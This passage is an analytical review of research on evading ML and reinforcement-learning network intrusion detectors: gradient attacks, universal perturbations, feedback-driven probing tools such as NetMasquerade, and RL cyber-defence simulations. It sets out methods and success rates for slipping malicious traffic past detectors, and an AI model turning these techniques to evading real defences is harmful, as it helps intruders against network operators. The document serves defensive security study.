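This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one, while keeping the total change within ε. A deep Q-network outputs estimated values instead of probabilities, so researchers convert its outputs to probabilities before calculating J as they would for any classifier.

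The predicted fall in J is ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, so small changes to many features add up. If a detector reads 76 features and every slope has size 1, an ε of 0.03 lowers J by 2.28. An attacker who can change only five of those features lowers it by 0.15. The predicted fall therefore depends heavily on how many features the experimenter lets the attacker change.

### The first tests on RL detectors

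*Evading deep reinforcement learning-based network intrusion detection with adversarial attacks* (Merzouk, Delas and colleagues, 2022) tested FGSM and BIM on a detector built on a deep Q-network. Both attacks badly degraded the detector, and BIM did more damage.

Merzouk, Neal, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial robustness of deep reinforcement learning-based intrusion detection*, then tested five training algorithms, 16 network sizes and three datasets, which makes 240 combinations. Besides deep Q-networks and PPO, they used:

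- QR-DQN, a deep Q-network that estimates the whole spread of possible future rewards instead of the average
- A2C, a simpler actor-critic method than PPO
- TRPO, PPO's predecessor, which also limits how far each update can move the policy

They trained each combination 70 times, with a reward of +1 for a correct label and −1 for a wrong one.

Merzouk (2024) gives detailed results in a doctoral thesis, *A Landscape of Adversarial Threats to Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection*. When FGSM could change each feature by up to 10 percent of its range (a budget of 0.1), the deep Q-network, QR-DQN and PPO detectors missed between 77 and 90 percent of attacks, averaged over network sizes. TRPO detectors missed 31 percent on UNSW-NB15, a dataset from 2015, and 67 percent on the older NSL-KDD. A2C detectors missed the fewest, at 27 and 54 percent respectively. BIM raised the miss rate by about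 10 percentage points on average.

A2C's lead did not carry over to messages recorded inside a car. On that data, *Adversarial robustness of deep reinforcement learning-based intrusion detection* found it the worst of the five, missing about 80 percent at the same budget, while TRPO missed 37 percent. A2C's miss rate on UNSW-NB15 also varied widely with network size, from 7 percent with some of the wider networks to 57 percent with the smallest. A detector can also achieve a low miss rate by labelling too much traffic malicious. A2C's F1 score, which penalises both missed attacks and false alarms, never exceeded 0.85 on the UNSW-NB15 training data, where deep Q-networks reached 0.94. This is consistent with A2C resisting evasion partly by raising more false alarms.

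Merzouk also tested transfer, in which the attacker computes the altered records against their own detector (the surrogate) and then uses them on a different one (the target), as black-box attackers usually do. The figures below are the percentages of UNSW-NB15 attacks that each target missed after BIM altered the records with a budget of 0.1.

| Surrogate | Target: deep Q-network | Target: PPO | Target: TRPO | Target: A2C |
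| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep Q-network | 84 | 45 | 32 | 1 |
| PPO | 30 | 43 | 19 | 1 |
| TRPO | 42 | 47 | 85 | 4 |
| A2C | 28 | 31 | 46 | 10 |

For deep Q-networks and TRPO, an attacker who guesses the training algorithm correctly does at least about twice as well as one who guesses wrong. Merzouk concludes that defenders should treat the choice of algorithm as sensitive information. Secrecy helps less on NSL-KDD, where detectors missed 38 to 59 percent of attacks altered to fool a detector trained with a different algorithm. But those figures include attacks that the detectors would have missed anyway. An ordinary neural network in the same thesis missed 26 percent of unaltered NSL-KDD attacks.

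### Records that no connection could produce

In all of these tests, the attacker could change every feature. Elsewhere in the thesis, Merzouk examines how this affects the records, using an ordinary neural network as the target. Datasets usually store a connection's protocol as a set of yes-or-no features, with a 1 for the protocol in use and a 0 for the rest. FGSM with a budget of 0.1 can turn a TCP connection into a meaningless record that is 0.9 TCP and 0.1 UDP.

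Merzouk checked the altered records for three faults: values outside their possible range, fractional values in yes-or-no features, and membership in more than one mutually exclusive category. On all three datasets, every record that FGSM or BIM altered had all three faults. Clipping values to their valid range, a usual step that Merzouk left out, would easily prevent the first. The other two are harder to avoid. A more selective method, which changes only about two features per record, still put 68 percent of the altered UNSW-NB15 records in more than one category. Related features must also agree with each other, but this fourth requirement is difficult even to write down in full.

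FGSM, BIM and the selective method also had almost identical effects on the target's detection rate, which Merzouk could not explain. Detection fell from 74.20 to about 25.80 percent on NSL-KDD and from 88.01 to 11.99 percent on UNSW-NB15. Each pair of figures adds up to 100, which suggests that the methods reversed every decision the network made, including its mistakes, so that altering an attack it had missed got that attack caught. A real attacker would leave the missed attacks unaltered and go almost entirely undetected.

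Merzouk and colleagues defend unrestricted changes as a worst case, arguing that real detectors "can only be more robust". That is true of the choice of features but not of the search, because FGSM and BIM are quick approximations and a better search may find a change that they miss.

### One change for every connection

A more careful attack came in November 2025, when Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a universal perturbation. This is a single change δ that makes a detector misjudge most of the malicious flows to which an attacker applies it. In symbols, the attacker chooses δ to maximise

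E over x in X₁ of 1{C(r(x + δ)) = benign}, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i

Here X₁ is the set of malicious flows, C(·) is the detector's label, and 1{·} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The function r recalculates the features that depend on others. The attacker therefore maximises the detector's miss rate. FGSM needs a new gradient for each flow, whereas an attacker can compute a universal perturbation in advance and apply it to every connection. About 600 training flows were enough to compute this perturbation.

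The target was the deep Q-network with 76 input features. Zhang and colleagues took two days of traffic containing three kinds of attack from the public CICIDS2018 dataset and split it at random into training and test sets. They trained ten detectors and kept the one nearest the median, which labelled 99.78 percent of the test flows correctly. Since 38 percent of the test flows are malicious, it missed at most 0.6 percent of the malicious flows. The random split inflates this accuracy because the test flows come from the same two days and the same attacks as the training flows.

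The white-box attacker has to follow the feature rules described earlier. It can change five features freely, while eight are recalculated and 63 stay fixed. These rules cut BIM's effect by more than half compared with a version that could change any feature, so miss rates from unrestricted experiments greatly overstate how well the method works when feature values must be consistent.

Even so, at a budget of 0.01, every method made the detector miss roughly 20 percent of attacks. At larger budgets, the miss rate levelled off at about 40 percent for FGSM, BIM and a universal perturbation built from FGSM steps. Zhang and colleagues did much better by changing the goal of the search. They looked for a perturbation that, when fed into the network on its own as if it were a flow, produced internal activity closely correlated with that produced by the altered flows. This was meant to make the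 perturbation dominate whatever it was added to. The miss rate rose to about 70 percent at a budget of 0.025 and about 90 percent at 0.03, where it stayed. The correlation goal doesn't include the label "benign", so it presumably succeeds because the network classifies the perturbation by itself as benign traffic.

FGSM and BIM, which tailor the change to each flow, levelled off at 40 percent, while a single change applied to every flow reached 90 percent. An attacker who can tailor the change should never do worse, since they could use the single change on every flow, so the 40 percent plateau reflects poor search rather than the detector's resistance. One possible reason is that the published search procedure follows the gradient of the five free features without including the recalculation of the other eight, so its steps may partly cancel out when those eight are recalculated. The 90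 percent figure is also only a lower bound on what a white-box attacker could achieve under these rules.

### Reading the accuracy figures

The detector's accuracy under the strongest attack was about 65 percent, which sounds less alarming than missing 90 percent of attacks. Both figures describe the same result. If the detector still labels the benign flows correctly, then

accuracy = 1 − 0.38 × 0.90 ≈ 0.66

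The same calculation reproduces the other results at the highest budgets, which suggests that the detector made almost no errors on benign traffic and that missed attacks account for nearly all of the loss.

| Goal of the search | Attacks missed | Reported accuracy | Accuracy from the formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The label "benign" (FGSM, BIM and the plain universal perturbation) | 40% | 85% | 85% |
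| Internal activity unlike that of the unaltered flow | 45% | 82% | 83% |
| High activity throughout the network | 75% | 72% | 71% |
| Activity that correlates with the perturbation's own | 90% | 65% | 66% |

A program that labelled every flow benign would be 62 percent accurate on this test set, so at 65 percent the detector is barely better than none. On a network where attacks are rare, the failure would be almost invisible in the accuracy figure. If 1 flow in 100 were malicious, a detector that missed 90 percent of attacks and made no other errors would still be 99.1 percent accurate.

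### The 2026 successor

In their follow-up study, Zhang and colleagues present a stronger attack, PX-UAP. They keep the white-box attacker and the three groups of features but change how they choose the perturbation.

FGSM only has to push a flow across the boundary between "malicious" and "benign", while the new method tries to push it as far past the boundary as possible. If the altered flow x + δ lies on the benign side at distance k from the boundary, the detector classifies every point within k of it as benign. For any other malicious flow x′ within k of x, adding the same δ gives a point within k of x + δ, so the detector classifies that as benign too. A larger k therefore means that the same perturbation works on more of the flows around x.

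Zhang and colleagues call the neighbourhood around x "misclassification-guaranteed", which is too strong for the method as they run it. They estimate k by moving from the altered flow back towards the boundary and measuring the distance between the flow and the point they reach. If another point on the boundary is closer, which is possible, misclassification isn't guaranteed in part of the neighbourhood. This doesn't affect the test results, which are counts of actual mistakes.

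PX-UAP adds a second stage, which estimates how much each feature contributes to a "benign" output and shifts more of the budget to the most influential ones. Concentrating on the top three features worked best. The algorithm keeps the original perturbation if the reweighted one does worse on the training data, so the second stage rarely weakens the attack.

The 2025 budget also caps each feature's change separately, while the 2026 budget caps the length of the whole change, √(Σδᵢ²), including the recalculated features. A 2026 budget of 0.13 lets one feature move by 13 percent of its range if the others don't change. The two papers' values of ε are therefore not comparable, and a higher ε in the 2026 paper doesn't mean a weaker attack.

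At a budget of 0.04, all the methods made the detector miss about 20 percent of attacks. At 0.09, the new search without its second stage and the 2025 method both reached 72 percent. The new search pulled ahead again at larger budgets and levelled off from about 0.13, where the detector's F1 score fell below 0.3. If false alarms stayed rare, that score means the detector missed more than 82 percent of attacks. The second stage added about 10 percent at small budgets, little in the middle of the range, and some more at the top. The new attack improves on the 2025 method, but by less than the 2025 method improved on earlier ones.

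The tests on other targets are more informative. The new search outperformed the 2025 method against a larger deep Q-network, a PPO detector and an A2C detector, all trained on CICIDS2018, and the second stage improved its results further. It also outperformed that method on two other datasets, with miss rates of about 78 percent on UNSW-NB15 and 43 percent on NSL-KDD. The NSL-KDD result is weak because detectors often miss about a quarter of those attacks even when the traffic is unaltered, and Zhang and colleagues allowed a budget of up to 0.45. They did not test any defence, so the results don't show how many fewer attacks a detector trained to resist such changes would miss.

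### Are these detectors really controllers?

Zhang and colleagues give adaptability to changing networks as a reason for using reinforcement learning, but their detector, as explained earlier, is effectively a classifier. The equation for its values shows this exactly. A deep Q-network learns

Q(x, a) = E[r | x, a] + γ E[max Q(x′, a′)]

Training draws the next flow, x′, at random, so the second term is the same constant for both labels. Call it c, let p be the probability that flow x is malicious, and use Merzouk's rewards of +1 and −1. Then

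Q(x, malicious) = 2p − 1 + c and Q(x, benign) = 1 − 2p + c

The detector labels a flow "malicious" whenever p is greater than one half, as a classifier would. The discount factor of 0.001 makes c tiny, but the conclusion would be the same at 0.99 because c cancels when the detector compares the two values. Merzouk's detectors have the same structure, since they also receive flows in random order.

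The attacks succeed for the reasons that similar attacks succeed on other neural networks. In Merzouk's thesis, FGSM with a budget of 0.1 defeated an ordinary two-layer network on UNSW-NB15 about as thoroughly as it did the two-layer deep Q-networks. None of these studies trains a classifier and an RL detector with the same network, data and attack, so they can't show whether reinforcement learning makes a detector easier or harder to fool. (The differences that Merzouk found between algorithms do suggest that the training method matters, even when the task is only classification.)

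A company that relied on this detector would miss the attacks however it had been trained, but the objection does limit what the results imply about controllers that act over many steps. An intrusion usually takes more than one connection, and the defence may need to catch only one of them. If a detector misses each malicious flow with a probability of 90 percent, independently of the others, an intruder who needs ten flows gets all of them through 35 percent of the time. At a miss rate of 40 percent, the chance is about 1 in 10,000. Assuming independence favours the defender, though, because flows from the same tool resemble each other, and a detector that misses one will probably miss the rest. Measuring this effect would require whole intrusions with their flows in order, but these experiments shuffle the flows.

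### What the attacker can change

The 2025 feature rules assume the sender has too much control over the packets that come back from the other machine. Two of the five free features count those packets and their bytes, and six of the eight recalculated features depend on those two. Neither Zhang paper includes the obvious further test of freeing only the three features that the sender controls more directly.

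The rules also treat increases and decreases alike. Zhang and colleagues justify the free features by listing what an attacker could do, such as padding packets, splitting them, injecting extra traffic or changing the timing. Most of these add bytes, packets or delay, which an attacker can usually do, but malware that has to send a 4,000-byte file cannot send only 3,000. The only limit on a decrease is that the result must stay within the range found in the data.

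A universal perturbation adds the same amount to every flow, so its practical effect depends on how the features are scaled. If the longest connection in the data lasted 120 seconds, a budget of 0.03 would allow a change of 3.6 seconds. That is minor for a long download, but a login attempt that normally takes a tenth of a second would take 37 times as long, which would noticeably slow an attacker trying thousands of passwords.

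The 2026 method may also make some records inconsistent again. After recalculating the dependent features, it scales down the whole change if the result exceeds the budget. Suppose a flow has 20 packets and 4,000 bytes, an average of 200 bytes per packet, and the attack raises the count to 40, which lowers the average to 100. Halving every change gives 30 packets and an average of 150 bytes. But 4,000 divided by 30 is 133, so the average no longer matches the packet and byte counts. Experiments that only alter recorded numbers can't show whether an attacker could turn any of these records back into working traffic.

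### What the attacker has to know

Both Zhang papers assume a white-box attacker, and the attacker in the 2026 paper also knows how the software prepares the features, including the scale that converts 3.6 seconds into 0.03. Someone who had broken into the defender's systems far enough to copy all this might have easier ways to avoid detection, such as switching the detector off. The assumption is more reasonable for a commercial detector, which a criminal might buy and take apart.

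The transfer tests weaken the assumption but don't remove it. Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations against each of their four CICIDS2018 detectors and applied them to the other three. At the largest budget, 0.15, the perturbations still had a substantial effect. But as in Merzouk's tests, the surrogate and the target were trained on the same dataset. An outsider would have to train a surrogate on traffic from different machines and users, and might not know which features the target uses.

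The figures also come from very few targets. In the 2025 experiment, the 90 percent is an average over 80 runs, but every run attacked the same trained detector, and only the random choices in the search varied. Merzouk retrained the target 70 times for each design and found wide variation. One deep Q-network design missed an average of 57 percent of UNSW-NB15 attacks under FGSM, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points between training runs. An attacker with a surrogate cannot know whether the target detector came from a more or less vulnerable run.

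## Experiments that send altered traffic

Outside a laboratory, an attacker can change a flow's features only by sending different packets, and the machine that receives them must still do what the attacker wants. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, explain why this is much harder than editing a table of features. Changing one packet also affects features the attacker did not mean to change, which may make the connection look more suspicious. The receiving machine may discard a packet if a header field is altered, and an exploit may stop working if the contents of its packet change.

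Timing also restricts the attacker, who can pad or delay a packet but can't send it before it exists. In a live exchange, the attacker must send each packet without knowing the replies that will follow, whereas an experimenter who edits a recorded exchange can use the last packet to decide how to change the first.

The attacker may also get no feedback. Intrusion detectors send alerts to the network's staff, not to the attacker. When a connection fails, the attacker can't easily tell whether a detector blocked it or the server was down.

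### Four attacks and their targets

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 tackle some of these obstacles. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems*, built NetMasquerade, which alters recorded attacks, from network scans to botnet traffic, and sends the results as packets on a testbed. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AdaDoS*, attack an emulated software-defined network with short bursts of traffic that clog a link. Domico, Noirot Ferrand and McDaniel (2026), in *The Role of Learning in Attacking Intrusion Detection Systems*, train small programs that could disguise traffic from hijacked household devices, but they test them only on flow records and send no packets. Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2026), in *NetGuise*, disguise one application's traffic as another's to get it past a censor. (This is a different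 group from the Wu and colleagues who describe how a defender revises its beliefs.)

All the targets were detectors or classifiers trained on labelled examples or normal traffic, and none was an RL policy. In three of the four studies, the attacker used reinforcement learning.

| Attack | Target | What the attacker knows | Setting | Success | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NetMasquerade | Six traffic detectors; no RL policy | Whether each probe got through | Altered recordings sent as packets on a testbed | 97% of malicious flows | 1,000 to 2,000 probes; about 76 hours of training |
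| AdaDoS | Supervised flood detectors; no RL policy | Only network delay, once deployed | Emulated network | 80% of bursts | 4.8 Mbps of attack traffic on average |
| Lightweight agents | Four types of supervised model; no RL policy | Varies from everything to nothing | Flow records; no packets sent | Up to 49% on average with full knowledge; 20% to 60% with none | 0.5 MB of memory and 6 ms of computing per flow, plus large delays |
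| NetGuise | Four supervised traffic classifiers; no RL policy | Nothing about the target beyond similar traffic | Altered recordings, some replayed in an emulated network | 82% with the whole opening of the connection in view; 33% packet by packet | Packet by packet: 3% more data and 50% more time |

### Learning from outside

NetMasquerade tests whether a detector will block an attack by sending harmless probes with the same packet sizes and timing and checking whether the machine behind the detector replies. This works because the detectors in the study sit in the traffic's path and drop what they flag. An RL policy learns from the replies which packets to alter or where to insert new ones. A separate neural network, trained on more than a million ordinary flows, then supplies sizes and delays typical of normal traffic. NetMasquerade makes at most ten changes to a flow.

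Feedback makes a large difference. Liu and colleagues tried the same number of random changes to packet timing, which got 11 to 22 percent of flows past the detectors. Random changes combined with junk packets got 39 to 53 percent past, while NetMasquerade averaged 92 to 99 percent. Against a detector called NetBeacon, the attack reached 36 percent of its final success rate after 200 probes and 89 percent after 1,000. When 5 percent of the feedback was wrong, success fell by only about 6 percentage points.

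Liu and colleagues argue that a few thousand probes are too few to trigger the scanning alarms in commercial products. But many probes fail early in training, and each failed probe is a connection that the detector has flagged. A defender who counted flagged connections from each sender would get some warning, unless the attacker spread the probes over many machines.

AdaDoS needs less information once it is running. The attacking program only measures the delay to its victim, which any user of the network can do. During training, however, a "teacher" program with a full view of the network's traffic statistics guided it, and the reward included a heavy penalty whenever the detector raised an alarm. An attacker would therefore need a practice network with a similar detector. After training on a small network, the program also worked on three larger layouts, where between 79 and 87 percent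 of its bursts escaped detection. Its success rate fell sharply when Shao and colleagues added noise to its delay readings.

The lightweight agents train offline against a surrogate. They did worst against XGBoost, an algorithm that combines many decision trees, evading it in only 16 percent of cases even with full knowledge of the model. Domico and colleagues attribute this to the abrupt boundaries of tree models, which give a learning attacker little guidance. Yet Liu and colleagues' rebuilt version of NetBeacon also uses XGBoost, and NetMasquerade got 98 percent of flows past it. The choice of features is a likelier explanation. Domico and colleagues' NetFlow detectors also use ports, protocols and reply traffic, none of which the agents could change, whereas NetMasquerade's targets rely on patterns such as packet sizes and timing.

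### Does the attack still work?

AdaDoS offers the best evidence that a disguised attack can still do damage. On a 10 Mbps link, it left other users about 0.1 Mbps, and 80 percent of its bursts went undetected. Ordinary low-rate attacks, which send bursts at fixed intervals, left other users more than 5 Mbps, and only 23 to 27 percent of their bursts went undetected. AdaDoS needed more traffic to do this, averaging 4.8 Mbps, nearly half the link's capacity, while the ordinary attacks sent between 1.5 and 3 Mbps. A heavier version of the ordinary attack did similar damage, but the detector caught about 70 percent or more of its bursts.

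For NetMasquerade, Liu and colleagues measured attack effectiveness only for two kinds of flood, which do harm through their high sending rate. The disguise hardly changed that rate. Their other recordings include botnet traffic and attacks on websites, which succeed only if two machines carry out a particular exchange. For those attacks, the 97 percent figure shows that the traffic avoided detection, not that the attacks still worked.

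The lightweight agents compute disguises quickly, but the disguises make each flow larger and slower. An agent trained with PPO took 5.7 milliseconds to compute a disguise and succeeded 48 percent of the time, while a gradient attack took 83 milliseconds and succeeded 59 percent of the time. The agent's disguise added an average of 25 kilobytes, 39 packets and 28 seconds to each flow. With that delay, an attacker who guesses passwords one connection at a time could make only about 3,000 guesses a day. The altered records also leave the reply counts unchanged, although a real server would acknowledge many of the extra packets.

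Success also depends on the type of attack. As Domico and colleagues allowed larger changes to the traffic, the success rate for hiding floods and password guessing rose by about 18 percentage points. It rose little for malware that keeps a foothold on a machine, probably because the malware's protocols and reply traffic still made it detectable.

### Committing to each packet in turn

*NetGuise* measures how much not knowing the upcoming packets weakens an attack. Its targets classify a connection from the first 30 packets, and the attacker may pad or delay those packets but not add, remove or reorder any. Wu and colleagues tested a full-window version, in which the attack program has all 30 packets before it changes the first, and a packet-by-packet version, in which it has only the packets so far and can't revise one after sending it.

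With the full window, the disguise worked for about 82 percent of flows in recordings of both VPN and mobile phone traffic. Packet by packet, it worked for 33.2 percent of the VPN flows and 5.6 percent of the mobile ones. The disguise counted as successful only if the classifier mistook the traffic for one chosen application, which is stricter than an intruder needs. If any wrong answer counts, the packet-by-packet rates rise to 56 percent for VPN traffic and 42 percent for mobile traffic. The success rate for an intruder who would accept any harmless label lies between the strict and loose figures.

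Wu and colleagues sent 200 of the disguised flows through an emulated network, and 80 percent still fooled the classifiers. This confirms that the packets are valid and that small timing errors do little harm. But the program had designed those disguises using the full window, so the test doesn't show whether an attacker could have produced them during a live connection. NetMasquerade also starts from a complete recorded flow. That is reasonable for a scan or a flood, in which the attacker can plan nearly every packet, but less reasonable for a website attack in which the next step depends on the server's reply.

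The attacker in *NetGuise* also needs a cooperating machine on the far side of the classifier to pad or delay the packets coming back, and someone attacking another organisation's server normally doesn't have one.

### What carries over to an RL controller

Some RL controllers, such as the flood controller by Duan and colleagues, act on risk scores from a separate detector. The policy misses attacks that the detector rates as harmless. Success in evading a detector therefore carries over almost completely to a controller that has no other evidence.

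AdaDoS carries over less well to a controller that uses several kinds of measurement. When it takes 99 percent of a link's capacity, a policy that monitors queue lengths, such as the one by Jamshidi and colleagues, should respond to the congestion even if the detector raises no alarm. The policy may still be unable to identify which sender to block.

As with recorded traffic, success rates for single flows or bursts overstate the danger if one detection is enough to stop the attacker. AdaDoS sends roughly one burst per second, and the detector catches about one in five. If a controller quarantined the sender after the first alarm, and detections were independent, the attacker would send only about four undetected bursts on average before being quarantined.

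A controller's choice of action also affects how much an attacker can learn. Liu and colleagues assume that the defence drops suspicious packets but doesn't block the sender's address, because many legitimate users may share it. Blocking the address would cut the probing short, but it would also let the attacker misdirect the defence. A few suspicious probes from a shared address would be enough to disconnect everyone else who uses it. None of the four studies tests this kind of misdirection.

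Some policies read flow features directly, like the deep Q-network detectors in the earlier experiments. Such a policy would probably be vulnerable to NetMasquerade, which defeated six different detectors using only pass-or-fail feedback, although Liu and colleagues did not test one. A PPO controller that draws its actions at random would give the attacker less consistent feedback. The closest evidence is from the tests with unreliable feedback, in which NetMasquerade became less effective but still worked when 30 percent of the answers were wrong.

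### The case that evasion is impractical

elShehaby and Matrawy accept that attackers can fool learned detectors in a laboratory but doubt that outsiders can do so on a real network. An outsider can't reach the feature table, usually doesn't know which features the detector uses, and can't ask it for a verdict. Someone with enough access to do these things could find a disguise by simple trial and error and would have no need for gradients.

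In their review of attacks published since 2022, they find that an outsider has three options: making random changes, watching for indirect signs such as slower responses, or training a surrogate on similar traffic. They argue that random changes can make an attack easier to detect and that indirect signs vary with the load on the network. Their objection to surrogates is that the botnet study *Adv-Bot* gives its attacker half of the target's training data.

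A detector that retrains regularly may have changed by the time an attacker has prepared altered traffic to evade it. To test this, elShehaby and Matrawy trained three detectors (two neural networks and a simpler linear model) on recorded traffic and retrained them after each day of data. The attacker had full knowledge of the detector on the first day and altered the features with gradient methods, including FGSM and BIM. All three detectors did badly that day. Altered flows built from the same knowledge had little effect the next day, when every detector was back above 90 percent on both accuracy and F1 score. Results were about the same the day after that. None of the retraining data contained altered traffic.

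The experiment shows that retraining can spoil an attack fitted closely to one version of a detector. It is weaker evidence about attackers in general, because this attacker never updates the disguise or looks for one that works on several versions of the detector at once. Changes that push a flow well past the decision boundary, as the universal perturbations of 2026 do, might survive retraining better. The dataset also contains different attacks on different days, so each retraining probably changed the detectors more than retraining on a day of ordinary traffic would.

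NetMasquerade's final stage of learning, which uses feedback from the target, took about an hour, so against a detector that retrains once a day, the attacker would have most of the day left to attack. Liu and colleagues didn't test a detector that retrains. Their attacker could in principle start again after each update, but it would need to send another thousand or so probes each time.

The dispute therefore depends largely on whether the attacker gets feedback. elShehaby and Matrawy's objection is persuasive for a detector that only sends alerts to staff. It is much less so for a defence that blocks traffic automatically, as an autonomous controller does, because a sender can usually notice being blocked. The packet-by-packet results in *NetGuise* support the sceptics on a different point, since they show how much a success rate can fall when the attacker has to work in real time.

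### When both sides keep adapting

Retraining helps more if the new data includes the attacker's disguised traffic. Wu and colleagues tested this over four rounds on the VPN recordings. In each round, the defender trained a new classifier on the original data plus the latest disguised flows, and the attacker then trained a new version of NetGuise in response. NetGuise's success rate fell from 82.4 percent to 62.8 after one round, then to 52.4, 46.8 and 43.5. Two rival attacks started at about 60 percent and ended at about 17.

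These figures come from the full-window version, so an attacker working packet by packet would start from a much lower rate. The defender also had the advantage of correct labels for every disguised flow in the new training data. A real defender would first have to find the disguised connections, which the classifier has just missed. Retraining on live traffic also gives an attacker a chance to poison the data.

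Giving the classifier more of each connection worked about as well as four rounds of retraining. When it used 50 packets instead of 30, the attacker's success rate fell to 43.6 percent, and at 100 packets it fell to 26.1 percent, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary traffic. However, the attacker in this test could still alter only the first 30 packets, and one who disguised the whole connection might do better. The defender also has to wait longer before it can act.

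Shao and colleagues found a similar pattern with AdaDoS. A detector trained on AdaDoS's own traffic caught it much more often at first, but the attacker recovered during 300 further training episodes, or a little over eight hours of attack traffic at 100 seconds per episode. The attacker could again learn from the detector's verdicts.

Schroeder de Witt, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Fixed Points in Cyber Space*, ask where such a cycle might end. A fixed point is a state in which neither side keeps changing its behaviour. They found that, under favourable conditions, a single round of retraining could harden a classifier so well that further attacks by the same method mostly failed. That would be a fixed point with no successful attacks, but they doubt it would last. The result holds for attackers who seek the smallest change that fools the classifier, and real attackers have little reason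 to restrict themselves to that. Someone who controls a botnet can easily switch to a completely different way of communicating with it, provided enough information still gets through.

*NetGuise* fits this pattern only partly. Its attacker kept within tight limits on padding and delay, yet still succeeded more than 40 percent of the time after four rounds of retraining. Each round lowered the success rate by less, from 19.6 percentage points in the first to 3.3 in the fourth, so more rounds of the same kind would probably not have brought it close to zero.

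Retraining may also make the defender worse at detecting attacks it had already learned to catch, because neural networks tend to forget old examples when they train on new ones. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit this. In *NetGuise*, the defender's new training data included disguised flows from the latest round only. Wu and colleagues didn't report whether the first round's disguises would have worked again by the fourth.

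Schroeder de Witt and colleagues expect automation to speed up the whole cycle, from months to hours or even milliseconds. They also point out that the contest isn't strictly zero-sum, because a botnet's owner and the defender both need the network to keep running. One outcome they consider plausible is "Whitelisting Hell", in which the defence drops all traffic outside a few narrow, constantly shifting patterns. An attacker would then have to predict the next permitted pattern and stay within it. This is a hypothesis, not an experimental result. Such a defence would also block legitimate users whenever their traffic strayed outside the permitted patterns, even if no attacker provoked it.

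## Simulated networks: new attackers and attackers trained against the defender

The experiments so far test whether a detector flags a single connection or burst. In a simulated network, researchers can test whether the attacker reaches its goal, because the defender acts throughout the intrusion and has several chances to stop it. They can also freeze the defender's policy and change only the attacker. Some test the defender against an unfamiliar attacker that follows a fixed script, while others train a new attacker against that specific defender, which comes closer to measuring the defender's worst-case performance.

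### Unfamiliar scripted attackers

McFadden and colleagues trained PPO defenders in MiniCAGE against BLine, Meander or both, then tested each defender against both attackers. The table gives average scores per episode, where 0 is perfect.

| Trained against | Score against BLine | Score against Meander | Score against a mix of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLine | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
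| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

The defender trained against BLine lost 104 points to Meander, more than five times what it lost to BLine. Even the defender trained against Meander lost 61.0 points to it, so unfamiliarity with the attacker accounts for about 43 of the 104 points. Unfamiliarity mattered more for the Meander-trained defender, which lost 79.0 points to BLine, 60 more than the BLine-trained defender did.

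A defender trained against both attackers lost less to each one than the specialist trained only against the other. But it lost 18 points more to Meander than the Meander specialist did, and 21 more to BLine than the BLine specialist did. McFadden and colleagues conclude that mixed training gave the best result against a mix of attackers, but its lead over BLine training was only 1.2 points, and its 95 percent confidence interval lies entirely inside that of the BLine specialist. The mixed-trained defender's worst result, −79.2, was no better than the Meander specialist's −79.0.

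McFadden and colleagues describe these case studies as illustrative, and the defenders were not especially strong. Leading entries in the original competition lost only about 20 points to Meander in 100 steps, so a better-trained defender might show a different pattern.

A change in the order of moves did similar damage. A defender trained to act before the attacker at each step lost 17.2 points in that order, but 72.7 when the attacker went first. The attacker had gained no new actions or knowledge of the defender. Defenders trained with the attacker going first were much less affected by a change in order, losing 15.8 points when the attacker went first and 21.0 when the defender did. A policy that relies on the order of moves is relying on a feature of the simulator, because attackers and defenders don't take turns on a real network.

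More varied training does not guarantee a good defender either. *Towards Attacker Type Agnostic Cyber Defense Agents* (Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis, 2025) used a different simulator, in which attackers learned alongside the defender. One attacker tried to control at least 80 percent of a 50-machine network, as a ransomware gang might. The other tried to get the data on a single valuable machine. Defenders trained against both did better on average than those trained against one. But the best win rate against the ransomware attacker was 31 percent, and no defender exceeded 4.6 percent against the other.

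Galinkin and colleagues attribute these results partly to the simulated sensors, which detect 60 percent of malicious activity and wrongly flag 10 percent of harmless activity. They also tried a defender with a specialist policy for each of the two attackers and a third policy that chose between them. This defender won 17.6 percent of its games, while a single policy trained against both attackers won 17.25 percent.

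### Small changes to the network and the script

*Beyond CAGE* tested six learned defenders on slightly altered versions of the CAGE Challenge 2 network. In one version, four workstations exchanged identities, and in another, two servers did, so the overall structure stayed the same. The defender that took second place in the competition chose each action by a vote among 37 PPO policies. Its total loss, summed over both attackers and three episode lengths, rose from 57 points on the original network to 166 after the workstation swap and 172 after the server swap. A single PPO policy lost more than the 37 policies on the original network, at 73 points, but less on the altered networks, at 95 and 166.

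The policies failed because each bit of their observation refers to one machine. During training, they learned separate responses for each machine, including which decoys to set up there. A decoy works only on a suitable operating system, so the learned choices no longer applied after the servers changed places. A hand-written defender that only restored machines scored about the same as before, although its loss was already 824 points.

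A company usually knows which operating system each machine runs, so swaps like these are unlikely in practice, but it may easily overlook a route between two machines. When the experimenters added new routes from the workstations to the servers, no defender's loss rose by more than 43 percent.

*Beyond CAGE* also tested RandomMeander, a less efficient version of the Meander attacker. Meander does not return to a machine after successfully exploiting it, even if the defender has since cleaned it. RandomMeander can attack any machine it knows about, so it wastes turns on machines it already controls. Three simple defenders (one that restored machines, one that acted at random and one that did nothing) all lost fewer points to RandomMeander than to Meander, but five of the six learned defenders lost more. The single PPO policy's loss rose from 23 to 38 points, and that of the 37 policies from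 19 to 27. Since RandomMeander was the weaker attacker against all three simple defenders, this is good evidence that unfamiliarity caused the learned defenders' extra losses. Those extra losses were modest, however, and the learned defenders still did far better than the simple ones.

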